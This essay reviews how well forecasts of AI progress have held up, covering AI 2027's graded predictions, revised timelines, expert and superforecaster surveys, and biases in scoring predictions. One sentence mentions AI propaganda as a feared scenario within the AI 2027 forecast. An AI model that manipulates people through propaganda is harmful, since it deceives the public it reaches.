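In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that progress on quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as its AI 2027 scenario had predicted. It had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted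 $18 billion.

The 65 percent figure depends on the authors' choice to average by category. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. One of the weakest grades was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. That grade was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025.

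At 65 percent of the original pace, progress forecast to take 21 months from publication, until the start of 2027, would take 32 months. Progress forecast to take 33 months, until the end of 2027, would take 51. The jump from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved that period back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

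Their personal forecasts moved in both directions. The milestones in the table are similar but not identical.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo) | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces a company's software engineers (Kokotajlo) | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces its human researchers (Kokotajlo) | even odds before 2029 |
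| November 2026 | AI that replaces its human researchers (all authors) | 2027 |

The January row comes from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian and adds that the authors then expected superintelligence in 2034. The April row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The method changed along with the dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted to "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from METR's time horizons. It was unclear how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which they can tie more directly to that milestone.

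METR's report on Anthropic then moved the dates again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. They all now think an AI that can replace human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

This is the latest grade, but it does not replace the 65 percent, which averaged benchmarks, revenue, valuation, compute and uplift at many companies. The new grade covers only how much AI speeds up progress at one company, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind it. It also uses a pace of 1.9 times the old one, which is the middle of a wide range. With AI responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the true figure is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, AI alone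 would raise the pace to only 1.24 times the old one.

The acceleration surprised even bullish forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Kokotajlo had given about a 4 percent chance to benchmark trends speeding up as they did. Mowshowitz writes elsewhere that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' statements should have prepared everyone for the report. But he still puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and he worries that some people are now overreacting.

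### Predictions of a slowdown

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that scaling up pretraining was yielding smaller gains. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

These reports were at least partly right about pretraining. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. But anyone who inferred that AI would stop improving was wrong, because developers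 got large gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The pause in scaling up training runs also doesn't prove that larger runs would have failed, since developers may have had cheaper ways to improve their models.

Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of the rising cost of reinforcement learning and long reasoning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicts that once developers find the best mix of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, they will scale up all three together, and progress will look like a mix of what was seen in 2025 and in 2022 to 2024.

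Nobody can score this yet, and it may be hard to score even in 2028. Ord would need to say which measure should slow and by how much. Developers might also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading laboratories, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they carried it out, progress would slow in 2027 for reasons unrelated to Ord's argument, and the slowdown would also excuse a missed date in *AI 2027*.

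### What the surveys asked

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, asking 2,778 respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave it even odds by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, which is 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to wording and partly to the time companies take to adopt technology. Wording probably explains a lot of it, since companies would have few reasons to employ anyone for another 69 years if machines did every task better and more cheaply. Because the median changes this much with the question, it is weak evidence for any particular date.

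Researchers have also noticed that people tend to predict AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the forecast. The 2047 forecast fits this pattern, but the 2060 forecast was 38 years ahead, and many current forecasts are less than ten years ahead.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. This is the strongest evidence that experts doubt pure scaling, but the survey set no deadline for scaling to succeed and left open which approaches count as current. If AGI came from models trained with far more reinforcement learning than those of 2025, both sides could claim to have been right.

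The Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts of experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. According to Williams, superforecasters in its 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI won one in July of that year.

The institute's expert panel was split in 2025 over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 30 percent or less. Williams writes that within about a year an AI system had produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of these problems, and that a mathematician working with Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The low estimates now look too low,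 although it is less clear whether the second problem counts as solved by AI.

Metaculus, a platform that pools public predictions, uses a less demanding definition of AGI than most. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that the median was about five years away in 2025, or around 2030, so the date apparently moved later by a few years while models were still beating benchmarks quickly. The *AI 2027* team also lengthened its timelines in the same period. Forecasters can reasonably move their dates later if they decide that the benchmarks matter less than they had thought.

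*Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* says that expert medians fell from roughly 2060 to 2033 in six years, but 2060 matches the old survey of researchers and 2033 comes from a different panel, Metaculus. The median fell by only 13 years between the two surveys of researchers.

### Benchmarks and wider change

The table collects dated forecasts from both camps, with their status in late November 2026.

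| Forecaster | Made in | Basis | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | compute and biology | AGI around 2050 | growth inputs too low; date open |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | judgement | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | happened in July 2025 |
| Lohn (CSET) | 2023 | GPT-4 coding curve | about 91% pass rate for $1 trillion by scaling alone | other methods did better for far less |
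| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | tenfold increases | AI researchers by 2027 "strikingly plausible" | open |
| Press reports | late 2024 | unreleased models | gains from pretraining shrinking | partly right; models kept improving |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | trends and scenario | superintelligence in 2027 | behind in 2025; ahead on one measure in 2026 |
| Musk | by early 2026 | public statement | AGI by the end of 2026 | about a month left |
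| Dettmers | December 2025 | limits of chips | one or two more years of scaling | open until December 2027 |
| Ge and colleagues | February 2026 | S-curve | growth slowing since mid-2025 | newer models exceeded the simple curve |
| Ord | 2026 | cost of RL and inference | slowing from 2027 | not yet due |

Sceptics seem to do worst at forecasting what models can do in tests, and enthusiasts at forecasting how soon the wider world will change. HotNews.ro reports that Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that people were lengthening their timelines as they recognised the "enormous inertia" of the real world. Second Thoughts quotes one of *AI 2027*'s authors acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

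A survey with fixed questions is a better test than a list of well-known forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 people predicted where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median predictions with the results. The last column shows how much of the predicted rise took place. For three benchmarks, the starting score includes OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open.

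| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
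| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The rule holds for public concern but not for revenue. These forecasters were not sceptics, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, yet they underestimated the companies' annualised revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure caused part of the error. But even with the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, the upper end of the growth rates many of them used would have given only $19 billion.

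Some individual forecasts show the reverse pattern. One forecaster, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, entered the same survey and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench and underestimated revenue.

"Real-world change" therefore covers several changes that have happened at different speeds. Customers have paid for AI sooner than enthusiasts expected, but voters have been slower to worry about it. Revenue shows that buyers find the models useful or hope to, but it falls far short of showing that AI has transformed the economy.

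The survey provides less evidence about sceptics. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the results slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could be chance. AI systems' repeated success on benchmarks is evidence against people who predicted they would fail, but much weaker evidence against those who doubt that tests measure general intelligence.

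### How memorable failures distort the count

Lists of bad predictions make both camps look foolish because people collect the worst ones. The annual State of AI Report is unusual in scoring all of its predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 (48 percent) as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. However, the report grades itself, and a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were.

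A reader can't tell from the superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast alone whether they were badly calibrated, and would need their whole set of answers to judge. Even if they were well calibrated, one in every 43 events to which they gave that probability should happen on average.

Timing creates another bias, even if someone records every forecast. A prediction that something won't happen can fail early but can't come true until its deadline. Suppose sceptics predict that AI will fail each of 100 tests for the next ten years, and they will turn out to be right about 70. If AI passes the other 30 at a rate of three a year, then after four years 12 predictions have failed and none has come true. Anyone who counted only the settled predictions would score the sceptics at zero out of 12.

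Predictions that AI will do something by a given date, by contrast, can be proved right at any time but not wrong until the deadline, so early counts favour the people who make them. Much of the current tally in favour of fast progress comes from open-ended sceptical forecasts that have failed, while the boldest predictions of AGI have not yet reached their deadlines. The 2025 survey avoids this problem because all its questions closed on the same day.

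### What a sceptic can still claim

Dan Williams takes the record seriously but remains a sceptic. His November 2026 essay breaks the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of improving AI, which will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far better than any human at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that these systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps compressing a century of technological progress into a decade.

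Williams says that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, and that a responsible sceptic can dispute only the speed and scale. Such a sceptic can argue that self-improvement may be slower than its proponents expect, that superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and that the transformation may be more gradual. Williams rules out calling current models fancy autocomplete, confidently predicting that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assuming that human abilities have some mysterious basis that machines could never copy.

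One of his general reasons for doubt is a prior, a judgement made before looking at the specific evidence. He argues that crazy things rarely happen, so a claim that the largest and fastest transformation in history will occur in the next few years needs extraordinary evidence. The principle is sound but harder to apply than it looks, because an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad also seemed crazy in 2022 and has since happened.

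Alexander starts from the opposite default. In the comments on his retrospective, he suggests giving equal chances to progress that is slower than the trend, on it and faster than it. Two of the three bring AGI within five to ten years, so he puts the probability of that at about 66 percent. This gives the trend too much weight, because nothing makes the three cases equally likely and the calculation assumes that staying on the trend leads to AGI, which sceptics such as LeCun dispute.

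Williams's position is easier to defend than a prediction that AI will stall, partly because "slower than they think" is compatible with superintelligence in 2035 or in 2100, and a sceptic who never gives a date can't be proved wrong. Enthusiasts also gain little from being right only about the direction of progress, since most of what they want governments and companies to do now depends on when superintelligence arrives.

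He also admits that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the people they call crazy may be right. He thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Alexander draws a similar lesson from Cotra's forecast. Many critics dismissed it as too uncertain to worry about, but its largest known error had made AGI look further away.
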